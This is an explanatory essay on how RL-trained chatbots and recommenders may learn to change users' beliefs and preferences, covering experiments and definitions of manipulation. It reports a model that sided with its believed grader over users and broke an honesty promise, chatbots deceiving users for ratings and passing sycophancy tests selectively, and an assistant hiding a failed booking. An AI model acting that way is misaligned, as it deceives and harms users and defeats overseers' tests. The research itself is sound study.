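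A single case like this proves little, and a model may recognise an obvious test. The researchers therefore changed the model's beliefs by training two copies of it on thousands of invented articles, memos and manuals. In one copy's documents, the grader preferred one style of code and users preferred another, and in the other's these preferences were swapped. The researchers then gave both copies ordinary programming tasks.

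If each copy writes in the style it believes the grader prefers, the model is putting the grader's preferences ahead of users'. The method needs the two to have conflicting preferences, because if the documents had described only the grader's taste, a model trying to help users might have inferred that users shared it.

Højmark and colleagues applied this method to four successive stages of one RL run, in which o3 learned to solve problems but received no safety training. They tested conflicts between the grader and one of three others: users, OpenAI's leadership or, as a control, an invented European law. Averaged over 14 sets of coding tasks, the model sided with the grader more at the late stage than at the early one in all three conflicts. This increase was clear on some sets of tasks and small or uncertain on others. The model's behaviour changed comparatively little when the conflict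 did not involve the grader.

A further test concerned honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor that it would not use a certain editing tool, but it could not finish its task without that tool. The documents for one copy described a grader that rewarded finishing the task and leaders who wanted honesty, and the documents for the other copy reversed this. The figures show how often each copy broke its promise:

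| Stage of training | Believed the grader rewards finishing the task | Believed the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

Beliefs about the grader made a difference of 16 percentage points at the early stage and 78 at the late one. The late model was more honest than the early one when it believed the grader rewarded honesty, and much less honest when it believed otherwise. A second test, which pressured the model to falsify a report, showed the same pattern.

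The method also gave sensible results on models whose tendencies were already known. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained a version of the open model gpt-oss-120b that cheated on programming tests. On one measure of style, this version's average bias towards the grader was 86 points, compared with 33 for the original model.

This is the most direct evidence so far that RL can teach a model to act on its beliefs about reward, but it comes from a single training run and mostly from short programming tasks. The models were not the o3 that OpenAI released. The invented documents may also have changed the models in unintended ways, although this would not easily explain why the effect grew between the early and late stages.

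The study also did not involve users who rate conversations. Højmark and colleagues think that a chatbot trained on human feedback might be most sensitive to reward in conversation, but they did not test this. If they are right, such a chatbot would serve its user's interests only when the user rewards it for doing so. It could also pass the sycophancy tests that OpenAI introduced after the GPT-4o update by answering honestly whenever it predicts that a grader will reward honesty, while flattering users the rest of the time.

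## What has been measured in real users

Much of the evidence comes from simulated users, whose reactions researchers wrote into a formula or a prompt. Trials with real people show fairly clearly that a chatbot's replies can change the people who read them. It is less clear whether one feed algorithm changes people more than another. Hardly any studies have tested whether a system in public use has learned to change people because doing so raises its reward.

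### One conversation with a chatbot

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, ran three experiments on how sycophancy affects users, with 2,405 people in the United States. In the most realistic one, 800 people each recalled a real conflict and discussed it with a chatbot for eight turns. Some got a chatbot that endorsed their actions about as often as leading commercial models do, and the rest got one that did not. Those who got the sycophantic chatbot rated themselves about one point more "in the right" on a seven-point scale and were half a point less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship.

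In the other two experiments, 1,605 people imagined themselves in a dispute in which Reddit users had judged them to be at fault, and read a single reply. The effects were larger here, at 1.6 to 2.1 points on how strongly participants believed they were in the right and 1.0 to 1.3 points on their willingness to make amends. When participants wrote a message to the other person in the dispute, 75 percent apologised or admitted fault after a critical reply, compared with 50 percent after a sycophantic one. Participants who believed that a human had written the reply trusted it more, but it influenced them no more than a reply labelled as AI.

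These comparisons have no neutral group because Cheng and colleagues found that readers often took neutral replies as approval. Part of the difference between the approval and disapproval groups may therefore come from critical replies making people doubt themselves. The researchers also measured intentions right after the exchange and did not check whether participants later apologised to anyone.

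People rated the sycophantic replies 9 to 15 percent higher in quality and were about 13 percent more willing to return to the chatbot that gave them. Williams and colleagues had to assume that some users reward harmful replies, but in this study ordinary adults rewarded replies that made them less willing to make amends. They probably gave the higher ratings because they enjoyed hearing that they were right, so the change in how they saw the conflict could be a side effect of the replies and not the reason for the ratings.

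A chatbot can also push people towards something they did not ask about. In *The Hidden Puppet Master* (Shen, Luvsanchultem et al., 2026), 1,035 people in the US and UK asked GPT-4o an everyday question, such as whether to start investing or whether mental health apps work. In most conversations, the model had secret instructions to pursue a goal that was either good for the user or bad for them, such as selling them paid apps. In the rest, it simply answered the question. Participants rated their belief in a related statement from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation, which lasted five to ten turns.

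The ratings moved by about 16 points on average, counting movement in either direction and including the conversations with no hidden goal. The median change was close to zero, and some of the movement is probably just people placing a slider differently the second time. The comparison between goals is better evidence. A harmful hidden goal roughly doubled the odds that a participant moved towards the harmful belief. Shen and colleagues did not test whether the change lasted.

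They also scored the transcripts with four existing methods for detecting manipulation or persuasion. Nearly all the scores were unrelated to how far people's beliefs had moved, and the strongest correlation was only 0.14. Searching conversations for manipulative language may therefore reveal little about which ones changed the user.

### A month with a chatbot

Two longer trials followed people for four weeks. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (2025), Fang, Liu and colleagues, from MIT and OpenAI, asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day. They randomly assigned each person to use text, a neutral voice or an emotionally engaging voice, and to discuss personal topics, impersonal topics or topics of their choice.

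The differences between designs were small. After adjusting for time spent using the chatbot, people with the engaging voice ended the month 0.03 points less lonely on a four-point scale than people with text, and 0.11 points less emotionally dependent on the chatbot on a five-point scale. They also used it for longer, averaging 6.2 minutes a day compared with 4.4.

People who used the chatbot more each day ended up lonelier and more dependent on it, and socialised less. But Fang and colleagues did not assign the amount of use. They adjusted for how lonely people were at the start, but something that happened during the month, such as a breakup, could have made someone both lonelier and more inclined to use the chatbot. The trial also had no group without a chatbot, so it cannot show the effect of a month with ChatGPT compared with a month without it. Average use was only 5.3 minutes a day,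 barely above the minimum, so the heaviest users remain mostly unstudied.

In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) controlled the chatbot's personality more precisely. They used a *steering vector*, a fixed pattern of numbers that researchers add to a language model's internal activity to strengthen or weaken a trait. The trait was relationship-seeking, which includes humour, displays of emotion, claims of personal experience and signs of interest in the user. They made five versions of the open model Llama-3.1-70B, from cold and formal to very warm, by varying the vector's strength from −1 to 1. They then had 2,028 British adults each talk with one version for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks.

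The warm versions lost much of their appeal. In the first session, people rated them 11 points more engaging than the cold versions on a 100-point scale, but only 4 points more by the twentieth. Attachment did not fade in the same way. Averaged over the month, people with warm versions were 6 points sadder when conversations ended, and this gap grew slightly. At the end, their desire for future AI companionship was 5.8 points higher than that of people with cold versions, after adjusting for how much each had wanted it beforehand. In a parallel trial of 1,506 people who each had a single conversation, the warm versions had made no detectable difference to this desire a month later.

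Kirk and colleagues assigned the chatbot's personality at random and found that it affected how much people said they wanted AI companionship. This is one of the clearest measurements of a preference shift caused by an AI system. It also gives some support to the premise that changed users bring in more reward, since someone who wants AI companionship is likely to return for it. That support is limited because the researchers scheduled the sessions and measured what people intended to do later, and people often don't follow through on their intentions.

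Engagement and attachment both peaked at moderate warmth, around 0.5, and very warm versions put people off. Kirk and colleagues placed the typical model released in 2025 at 0.28 on the same scale. A company that tuned a chatbot's warmth to get the best immediate ratings would therefore end up close to the level that produced the most attachment, even if it never measured attachment.

The warm versions had no detectable effect on users' loneliness, depression, anxiety or general wellbeing. People who discussed emotional topics ended with slightly worse emotional health than people who discussed politics, by 0.06 standard deviations, and relied on the chatbot more. Fang and colleagues found slightly less dependence among people given personal topics, but their comparison group could talk about anything, including personal problems.

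Kirk and colleagues also looked for people who came to want the chatbot more while liking it less, which they regard as a sign of dependency. They found this pattern in 23 percent of participants. Ratings fluctuate from week to week, so some of these people probably fit the pattern by chance, and the difference between versions is more informative. For every 23 people who got a warm version instead of a cold one, one more person showed the pattern. The figure was one in 11 when people who discussed emotional topics with a warm version were compared with people who discussed politics with a cold one.

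### Experiments on feeds

The chatbot trials compared behaviours that researchers had designed. Several feed experiments compare a platform's own ranking with an alternative, so they come closer to testing whether the choice of algorithm changes people.

The largest experiment took place during the 2020 US election. For *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior in an election campaign?* (2023), Guess, Malhotra and colleagues worked with Meta to show some Facebook and Instagram users the newest posts first instead of a ranked feed. These users spent much less time on the platforms and saw more political content, but their political attitudes did not measurably change.

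Liu, Hu and colleagues built a video site that resembled YouTube and used its real videos and recommendations (*Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects*, 2025). They made the recommendations either politically balanced or increasingly slanted. The slanted recommendations affected what people watched but had little effect on their opinions about policy.

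Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues did find an effect in *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (2025). Their participants installed a browser extension that reordered their feed on X, formerly Twitter, as it loaded, so the researchers did not need the company's help. A language model identified posts that expressed hostility to the other party or support for undemocratic actions, and the extension showed people more or fewer of them. People who saw fewer felt warmer towards the opposing party, and people who saw more felt colder.

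*The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) reports a 2023 experiment that randomly assigned active American users of X to its algorithmic "For You" feed or to a chronological feed of the accounts they followed. Users who switched to the algorithmic feed became more engaged, and more conservative in their policy priorities and in their views on the war in Ukraine and the criminal investigations into Donald Trump. They became 4.7 percentage points more likely to prioritise issues that Republicans favour, according to Particle.news' *Nature Study Finds X's 'For You' Algorithm Skews Exposure Right*. Switching from the algorithmic to the chronological feed had no comparable effect.

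| Experiment | Participants | Length | Effect on attitudes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guess and colleagues, ranking off | About 23,000 on Facebook and 21,000 on Instagram | Three months | None detected |
| Liu and colleagues, slanted suggestions | Nearly 9,000 in four experiments | Short sessions | Little or none |
| Piccardi and colleagues, hostile posts moved up or down | 1,256 | Ten days | About 2 points on a 100-point scale of warmth |
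| Gauthier and colleagues, ranking on | 4,965, including those below | Seven weeks | 4.7 percentage points on policy priorities |
| Gauthier and colleagues, ranking off | As above | Seven weeks | Little or none |

Length of exposure explains only some of the disagreement between studies. A session on a video site may be too short to change anyone's politics, but the longest experiment also found no effect, while Piccardi and colleagues found one in ten days. Unlike the other researchers, they selected posts for their hostility, whereas switching to a chronological feed changes many things at once, and some of those changes may cancel out.

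Whether a study finds an effect also depends on which outcome it measures. *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* reports that the algorithm did not affect which party people supported or how much they disliked the other side. The experiments on Facebook and Instagram found no effect on these outcomes either. X's algorithm did change opinions about issues in the news, which are probably easier to influence than party loyalty.

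The most persuasive explanation is that the effect depends on whether the algorithm is switched on or off. The Facebook and Instagram users had already lived with ranked feeds for years, so turning the ranking off could reveal only the effects that wear off within three months. X's algorithm led people to follow conservative activists, whose posts kept appearing in the chronological feed, so switching the algorithm off did not remove all of its influence. The result for users who left X's algorithm agrees with the result from Meta, and the two experiments conflict much less than their headlines suggest.

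However, comparing the two directions of switching feeds on X gives weaker evidence than the comparison within each direction, because users had picked their own starting feed. People who preferred a chronological feed may have been easier to influence, or may have had different politics.

None of these experiments shows why a ranking favours certain content. Nature Asia reports that X's algorithm showed more conservative and activist posts and fewer from traditional news outlets. It may have done so because people click on and reply to such posts. That would be enough to explain the ranking, even if changing users' opinions never increased the system's reward.

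### A sleep reminder that kept people awake

A recommender keeps learning from the people it influences, so a brief change to a feed can have effects after it ends. Luo, Yao and Zhang (2026), in *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions*, studied this on one of China's largest short-video platforms. The platform had asked 28 celebrities to record short videos telling viewers that it was late and they should go to sleep. For eight days in spring 2022, the platform raised the ranking scores of these videos between 1 and 5 a.m. for a random tenth of its users. The boost stopped for each user after one reminder.

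Luo and colleagues compared 100,000 of these users with 100,000 others. During the campaign, late-night use rose by 14.75 percent and total use by 2.2 percent, although the boost changed at most one of the roughly 400 videos an average user receives a day. Total use stayed about 1 percent higher for six weeks. Late-night use was still 3.6 percent higher in the eighth week.

Their explanation is that the reminders acted as an accidental experiment for the recommender. Before the campaign, it seldom showed celebrity videos to some people who would have enjoyed them, so it had no data showing that they would. The boost made it show them these videos, much as a bandit algorithm tries options to learn which work. When people responded, the recommender updated its estimates of their preferences and kept serving related content after the boost ended. Krueger and colleagues would call this an auto-induced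 distributional shift.

The later feeds fit this account. In the eight weeks after the campaign, the share of gaming videos was about 4 percent higher than in the comparison group, the share of anime was 2.5 percent higher, and the shares of news and books were lower. Categories that had often appeared alongside celebrity videos in earlier feeds tended to gain the most. Use of live streams, which the boosted ranking does not control, stayed the same.

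Alternatively, the reminders may have acted as advertisements that made people keener on celebrities and related entertainment. Luo and colleagues conclude that this is unlikely to explain the whole pattern, though they cannot rule it out. Advertising should have made people more likely to watch celebrity and entertainment videos when the feed offered them, but people became more likely to watch what it offered in almost every category, with no clear link to celebrities.

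There are other reasons for caution. The recommender takes the time of day into account, so some of the change in content could have come from people watching more at night. The effect is also remarkably large for one video of under thirty seconds. Only 18 percent of users in the boosted group received a reminder. For people who saw one because of the boost, the estimated rise in late-night use equals 93 percent of the average user's late-night use. That average includes people who never open the app at night, so the rise was smaller relative to these viewers' own usual level, but still large.

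Luo and colleagues assume that the viewers already had a taste for this content and that the recommender detected it. The data would look the same if weeks of games and anime had created the taste. Either way, there is no evidence that the recommender had learned to change anyone. It adjusted its recommendations to people's responses, which defeated the purpose of the campaign.

### Training a system to steer people

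Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan (2020), in *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making*, tested whether a program trained by RL can learn to steer real people. They first recorded people playing simple games and trained a neural network to predict their choices. They then used RL to train a second program, the adversary, against this network, and had the adversary play against new human participants.

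In one game, people repeatedly chose between two options, and before each turn the adversary decided whether each option would give a reward. It tried to make people prefer one option, the target, but had to assign 25 rewards to each option over 100 turns. People nevertheless chose the target about 70 percent of the time. The adversary attracted them with early rewards on the target, then used up the other option's rewards on turns when they were unlikely to choose it.

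In a second game, people had to press a button when they saw one symbol and not press it when they saw another. The adversary increased their mistakes by almost 25 percent by arranging the order of the symbols. In a third game, people invested money with the adversary, which decided how much to return. It learned to maximise its own earnings when rewarded for doing so, and to even out the earnings of both sides when rewarded for fairness.

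These experiments show that a system can learn to exploit patterns in people's choices by using a model of people learned from records. Commercial recommenders have what this requires, since platforms have far more records and Pinterest has trained an RL policy on simulated viewers. But Dezfouli and colleagues rewarded the adversary for steering people, whereas a recommender would have to discover that steering gets clicks, and many other ways of getting them might work better. The adversary also influenced choices only within a short game, which is a much smaller effect than changing what someone wants in life.

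### What Claude's users approve of

Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, has studied the chatbot in everyday use. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1.5 million Claude conversations from one week in December 2025. The researchers looked for exchanges that could lead a user to believe something false, adopt a value judgement that was not really her own, or act against her values. They call this *disempowerment potential*. To protect privacy, they had language models read the conversations, rate each from "none" to "severe" and summarise the patterns.

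Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, a severe potential for false beliefs, appeared in 0.076 percent of conversations, or about one in 1,300. Moderate or severe potential of any kind appeared in about 8 percent of conversations on relationships and lifestyle, but in less than 1 percent of those on software. In a typical severe case, a user suspected that people were following her, Claude emphatically confirmed it, and she returned with a larger theory. Claude more often agreed with a false belief that the user had brought and wanted confirmed, and rarely invented one.

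In 0.048 percent of conversations, there were signs that a user had adopted a false belief and acted on it, for example by ending a relationship or confronting supposed conspirators. Most of these users expressed no regret. Other users had sent a message that Claude wrote for them, usually to a partner or relative, and regretted it at once because it did not sound like them. Both kinds of case are probably undercounted, since few people return to a chatbot to report that its advice went wrong.

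In a separate set of conversations that users had rated, those with moderate or severe disempowerment potential received a thumbs-up more often than average. Sharma and colleagues also tested a reward model trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies. It sometimes gave the more disempowering of two replies the higher score. Training a chatbot on either the users' ratings or the model's scores would therefore sometimes reward replies that could harm the user's judgement.

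In Krueger's terms, this suggests that the incentive is present in real feedback. It does not show that training revealed the incentive to Claude or that Claude pursued it. Sharma and colleagues found that moderate and severe cases became more common in the feedback data between late 2024 and late 2025, but they do not attribute the rise to any model version. Different people may have been giving feedback, or users may have come to trust AI with more personal matters.

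The topic of conversation could also explain the ratings, since people may rate a conversation about their marriage more warmly than one about a bug in their code, whatever the chatbot says. The severity scores are also imprecise. More than 95 percent of the model's scores were within one level of a human's, but on a four-level scale, an error of one level can make a moderate case look severe. For something as rare as one conversation in 1,300, a few such errors in every thousand would distort the total considerably.

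### The missing evidence from recommenders

No published study appears to have shown that a recommender in public use learned to change its users because doing so raised its reward. To test this properly, a company would have to train two versions of a recommender on the same kind of reward, but give only one of them credit for clicks that come after a change in the user. It would then have to assign users to the two versions at random for months and ask them, outside the app, what they want and believe. If the version with that credit changed people more, the company would still need to check whether the extra reward came from that change or from better planning of the sequence of videos.

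Outside researchers can reorder a feed with a browser extension or use a setting the platform offers, but they cannot retrain the ranking algorithm or see what it was rewarded for. Even the 2020 experiments, which Meta's cooperation made possible, tested a finished algorithm. Luo and colleagues had detailed records from the platform they studied, but never learned how large the boost to the sleep reminders was.

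The lack of public evidence is only weak evidence that recommenders haven't learned to change their users, because people outside the companies might be unable to tell if they had. It isn't evidence that they have, either, and short horizons and small gains are good reasons to think that some never did. Companies could test for the effect by adding a survey of users' preferences to the feed experiments they already run, but no company has published results from a survey done for this purpose.

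## When influence counts as manipulation

If a company surveyed its users and found that its feed had changed what they want, it would still have to decide whether that was a problem, because every useful system influences its users. A map changes the route a driver takes, and a chatbot that never changed anyone's mind would be no use for advice. People call some influence "manipulation" to mark it as wrong, but they disagree about what makes it wrong.

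### Four tests for AI systems

In 2023, Carroll, Chan, Ashton and Krueger proposed four tests: incentive, intent, covertness and harm. Their definition of manipulation uses the first three. A system manipulates someone if it intentionally and covertly acts as though it were pursuing an incentive to change them. Franklin, Tomei and Gorman (2023), in *Strengthening the EU AI Act*, recommend the same three tests to lawmakers, though they have some doubts about covertness.

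A system has an *incentive* for a behaviour if the behaviour raises its reward in training. Researchers can check this without looking inside the system by comparing the rewards of conversations with and without the behaviour, as Sharma and colleagues did with the ratings of Claude's users. But many harmless systems have such incentives. A map service benefits if drivers trust it, and it can earn their trust by giving accurate directions. Manipulation can also occur without an incentive. The training data of a language model trained only to predict text may include thousands of messages in which people guilt-trip their relatives. The model might guilt-trip a user because that is how such messages usually continue, although nothing in its training rewarded it for influencing anyone.

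The test of *intent* separates a systematic pattern from an accident. Franklin and colleagues quote a definition under which a system intends a behaviour if it can be understood as reasoning or planning about how the behaviour affects some objective. Researchers can look for this by changing whether the behaviour achieves the objective and checking whether the system still does it. Yue and colleagues had the judge in their CogManip benchmark read the model's private reasoning for signs of strategy. This is less reliable, because the chatbots trained by Williams and colleagues usually described their manipulation as good for the user. Honest persuasion also involves intent. For example, an exercise app that urges a patient to do her stretches and explains why is trying to change her behaviour.

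*Covertness* is the degree to which a person is unaware of the specific ways a system is trying to change her. Researchers could ask users how they think the system influences them and compare their answers with the results of experiments on the system. They could also explain the technique to a random half of the users. If the influence depends on secrecy, it should weaken in that half. But influence can be manipulative without being covert. Whenever a user tries to log off, a companion chatbot might tell her it will be lonely, and she may stay even though she can see exactly what it is doing. Covertness alone also doesn't make influence manipulative, since hardly anyone knows how a search engine orders its results.

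*Harm* means that the influence leaves someone worse off. Spending records, wellbeing surveys and later regret all provide some evidence of it, though most of the Claude users who seemed to have acted on a false belief expressed no regret. Honest advice can also do harm, for example if a sensible investment loses money. Manipulation can leave someone better off, as when a friend guilt-trips a woman into not going back to an abusive partner, but an honest way of helping her would still have been preferable.

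### What philosophers take manipulation to be

Philosophers have mostly looked for one feature that all manipulation shares. Robert Noggle's Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy article, *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018, revised 2026), starts with Irving, who has failed to persuade Tonya with reasons. Irving might then exaggerate the advantages of his plan, nag her, make her feel guilty, threaten to sulk, or make her doubt her own judgement. All of these seem manipulative, but it is hard to say why.

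One answer is that manipulation bypasses reason. Subliminal advertising would be a clear example if it worked as well as people imagine. But Tonya goes on reasoning whichever tactic Irving uses, so on a strict reading none of them is manipulation. On a looser reading, manipulation is any influence that works by something other than reasons, but that would wrongly include graphic warnings about smoking and dressing up for a job interview.

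The trickery account counts fewer kinds of influence as manipulation. It holds that a manipulator leads someone into a faulty state of mind, such as a false belief, an emotion that doesn't suit the situation, or too much attention to something unimportant. Shakespeare's Iago does this to Othello. A warning that makes smokers as afraid as they ought to be doesn't count, because their fear suits the danger.

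Some philosophers who accept this account count an influence as manipulation if the influencer believes the resulting state of mind is faulty, and others only if it really is faulty. A feed that maximizes clicks has no beliefs about whether its readers' anger is justified, so only the second version applies to it easily. Someone else must then judge whether the anger is justified, and a company may be badly placed to do that when the subject is politics.

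Nagging and sulking don't have to involve trickery. Tonya knows what Irving wants and gives in to make him stop. Some philosophers therefore describe manipulation as pressure that falls short of coercion, as when a doctor makes it clear that he will be upset if the patient refuses a drug. Most of them claim only that some manipulation is pressure, because a manipulator can also mislead people without pressuring them.

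Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019), in *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation*, define manipulation as hidden influence. A manipulator intentionally influences a person's decision by exploiting a weakness in how they make decisions. The person isn't aware of the influence and couldn't easily discover it. They argue that digital platforms are well suited to manipulation because platforms hold detailed records of people's weaknesses and can adjust what each user sees in real time.

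Guilt trips are often obvious, which seems to conflict with defining manipulation as hidden influence. Susser and colleagues suspect that in such cases the manipulator tried to hide the strategy and failed. They argue that once a person recognises an influence, she can take it into account like anything else that bears on her decision. On their account, an obvious guilt trip is therefore only attempted manipulation.

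This reply doesn't fit a teenager who openly nags for a new phone. It also assumes that people can discount an influence once they notice it. Yue and colleagues scored how well simulated users kept to their own judgement while talking to chatbots. Emotional blackmail, which is usually hard to miss, had the strongest negative correlation with these scores (−0.81), followed by encouraging dependence (−0.73). The figures may not hold for real people, but they are a reason not to limit safety tests to hidden influence. Ashton and Franklin also think that manipulation can work on people who know about it and understand how it works.

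Other philosophers look at the manipulator instead of the method. Michael Klenk argues that manipulators are careless, in that they use whatever works and disregard whether it shows the other person a good reason to agree. This fits reinforcement learning that rewards clicks well, because the training keeps whatever raised the reward. Shlomo Cohen doubts that manipulation has a strict definition, and thinks that cases only resemble the typical ones to varying degrees.

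Researchers also disagree about what people lose when they are manipulated. Susser and colleagues think the deepest harm is to autonomy, since people who don't recognise an influence act for reasons that are not their own. *Autonomy and online manipulation* replies that a manipulated person can remain fully autonomous. On this view, researchers have to measure whether a technology reduces autonomy rather than infer it from the definition of manipulation.

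### Whether a system without human intentions can manipulate

Many definitions of manipulation require an intention, which makes them hard to apply to a recommender, since it has no thoughts about its users. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy article describes an algorithm that tests different content, notifications and layouts for an app, and keeps those that increase some behaviour, such as buying. Such an algorithm could easily arrive at tactics that people would call manipulative if a designer had chosen them.

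Such an algorithm could be manipulating people without intending to, or only doing something similar to manipulation. Examples of human behaviour support the first view. Kate Manne describes a woman called Joan who gives extravagant presents to relatives who neglect her, apparently to make them feel guilty, although she does not consciously intend this. Young children also seem able to manipulate their parents before they can form complicated plans. If Joan and the children are manipulating people, manipulation does not require a conscious intention.

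A *functional* account keeps the idea of intention but defines it by behaviour. A system intends an effect if it would have acted differently had its action not produced that effect. A feed that gets more clicks when readers are uneasy intends their unease if it would have shown fewer crime stories had those stories made nobody uneasy. A feed that optimises only for immediate clicks does not intend the loss of trust that clickbait causes, because it would show clickbait even if trust were unaffected.

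Researchers can make this comparison during training or afterwards. Evans and Kasirzadeh's definition of exploited tampering compares two training runs, while Højmark and colleagues compared finished copies of a model. The two methods can give different answers. For example, a feed that learned to show crime stories by training on other people may, after training, keep showing them to a reader who never becomes uneasy. The stories would stop if engineers retrained the feed on readers like this one, but not if they only gave the finished feed such a reader.

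Comparing training runs may be too lenient a test of intention. Some orchids resemble female bees, and males that try to mate with them spread their pollen. Evolution would not have produced the disguise if it didn't work, so by the same reasoning the orchid intends to deceive bees. Hal Ashton has proposed stricter conditions, which Franklin and colleagues summarise. The system must have had other possible actions, be able to recognise the outcome when it happens, predict that the action will lead to it, and benefit from it. These conditions exclude the orchid, but they also exclude a feed that predicts only clicks, because it cannot recognise unease.

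A better reply is to accept that the orchid intends its effect, and to give up the idea that intention in this sense requires a mind. Saying that a feed intends an effect then means that the effect explains the feed's behaviour. This is useful to know because blocking one tactic may only produce another, as happened when Williams and colleagues filtered out lies about failed bookings.

Functional intention is not enough to blame anyone, however. *Manipulation and the AI Act* (2025) lists several places to look for an intention that could support blame, including the designer's aims, the product's purpose and the user's intention. Blame can also depend on whether someone should have foreseen the effect, as in the law of negligence. This test suits RL best because designers seldom choose the tactics a system learns. It also becomes stricter as more effects become known. Researchers have published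 experiments in which chatbots learned to deceive users to get good ratings, so a company that trains on ratings can hardly call the same result unforeseeable.

### Five cases

The tests can be compared on five cases, all of them simplified:

- **Jazz feed.** A music service trains its feed on months of listening. The feed plays accessible jazz first, because listeners then come to enjoy more difficult albums and stay longer.
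- **Outrage feed.** A news service trains its feed on months of clicks. The feed shows stories that make readers angry, because angry readers click more.
- **Therapy chatbot.** A clinic trains a chatbot on patients' symptoms at the end of treatment. It openly teaches a depressed man to question his belief that he is worthless.
- **Mathematics tutor.** A human tutor starts a reluctant pupil on puzzles that she knows he can solve, and he comes to love mathematics.
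- **Booking assistant.** A travel company trains an assistant on users' ratings. It fails to book a flight, and hides the error by persuading the user not to travel.

| Test | Jazz feed | Outrage feed | Therapy chatbot | Mathematics tutor | Booking assistant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incentive | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Intent | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Covertness | Yes | Yes | No | Partly | Yes |
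| Harm | No | Probably | No | No | Probably |
| Bypassing reason, read loosely | Yes | Partly | No | Partly | No |
| Trickery | No | If the anger is unwarranted | No | If she passes easy puzzles off as hard | Yes |
| Pressure | No | No | No | No | No |
| Hidden influence | Doubtful | Yes | No | Doubtful | Yes |

The tests of incentive and intent don't distinguish between the cases if the tutor's pay or pride counts as her reward. They identify influence that a system has learned because it increases the system's reward, whether that influence is good or bad. They would exclude Jiang and colleagues' short-sighted recommender, which gained nothing from narrowing a user's tastes.

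Like the outrage feed, the jazz feed has an incentive and acts on it without its listeners being told, so it counts as manipulative under the definition that leaves out harm. Susser and colleagues could exclude the jazz feed on the ground that it exploits no weakness, but that depends on whether coming to like what one hears often is a weakness.

Disclosure is a better test for telling the two feeds apart. The music service could label its playlist "a way into jazz" and would probably lose few listeners, since many people would like to enjoy jazz. A news service that labelled its stories "chosen to make you angry" would probably lose more of its audience. People have much less reason to complain about an influence they would still accept if they understood it.

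Ashton and Franklin argue that "causal analysis alone won't cut it" and that we can distinguish welcome changes from unwelcome ones only by the user's *meta-preferences*. These are preferences about one's own preferences. One author dislikes mushrooms but wishes he didn't, so he would welcome a feed that changed his taste. Someone else might enjoy angry news but wish she didn't. Ashton and Franklin suggest that a recommender could ask for consent before showing something likely to change a user, much as film ratings warn viewers about a film's content. They concede that a system might get round this by changing the meta-preferences too. It is also unclear whether to ask the user before or after the change.

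The therapy chatbot does well because of details that could easily have been different. If the clinic had trained it on how patients felt right after each session, it might have learned to reassure them instead of treating them. The tutor's case depends on whether she is honest. If she tells the pupil that easy puzzles are hard, she tricks him, and he benefits from the trick. Many philosophers would say that the benefit can outweigh the wrong of tricking him.

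The booking assistant is the most manipulative, although it doesn't bypass the user's reason. It gives her reasons, such as bad weather at her destination, and she weighs them. This fits Claudia Mills's description of manipulators as people who offer bad reasons disguised as good ones. The assistant has no lasting effect on what the user wants, while the jazz feed has one but is hard to call manipulative. Measuring preference shifts and detecting manipulation are therefore different tasks, and a company that did only one would miss some of the harm.

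### The European ban on manipulative AI

Regulators need a definition of manipulation they can apply to real products. The European Union has one in Article 5(1)(a) of its AI Act, which has applied since 2 February 2025. Companies that breach Article 5 risk fines of up to €35 million or 7 percent of their worldwide annual turnover (Pingen, 2025).

Two days after the ban took effect, the European Commission published its *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025). They are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*, a commentary by a privacy think tank, the guidelines set four conditions for the ban:

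1. Someone puts an AI system on the market, puts it into service or uses it.
2. The system deploys subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
3. The techniques have "the objective or the effect of materially distorting" people's behaviour. They must appreciably impair people's ability to make an informed decision, and lead to a decision that people would not otherwise have made.
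4. The distorted behaviour causes significant harm, or is reasonably likely to cause it.

All four conditions must hold, and there must also be a plausible causal link between the technique, the change in behaviour and the harm.

#### Influence that nobody intended

The Commission's original proposal covered only systems meant to distort behaviour. Lawmakers later added "or the effect", so a company can break the law without intending to distort anyone's behaviour. Tactics a system learned through RL can therefore meet the third condition.

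The second condition is less clear, because "purposefully manipulative" seems to require a purpose. The guidelines apply the phrase to techniques that exploit cognitive biases, psychological vulnerabilities or circumstances that make people easier to influence. Under them, a system can manipulate people without its provider intending harm, but there is an exception if the result is incidental and the provider has taken appropriate steps to prevent and reduce it.

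A company whose feed had learned to provoke anger would have a weak claim to that exception, because training repeatedly rewarded the tactic, which makes it hardly incidental. The functional account of intention suggests testing this by retraining the feed in a simulation where anger brings no extra clicks. If the tactic disappeared, the company could not easily call it an accident. The owner of a recommender that narrowed people's tastes purely as a side effect would have a better claim, provided the owner had tried to limit the narrowing.

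The guidelines also exempt a chatbot that misleads people through "hallucinations", errors that it presents as fact, if the provider has warned users about them. The booking assistant should not qualify, because its false statements follow a pattern that raises its ratings, whereas hallucinations need not raise ratings. But a regulator would need many conversations and the reward that the company trained on to tell the difference.

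#### Slow changes in what people want

Article 5(1)(a) concerns distorted behaviour and decisions, not preferences. Franklin and colleagues criticised this in the June 2023 draft, because a system could change someone's preferences now and affect her behaviour only much later, when the link might go unnoticed. They proposed also banning systems that purposefully and materially distort preferences, but the final text still omits preferences. Under the guidelines, the ban on subliminal techniques also covers influence on people's values and opinions, which closes part of the gap, but a distorted decision and significant harm must still follow.

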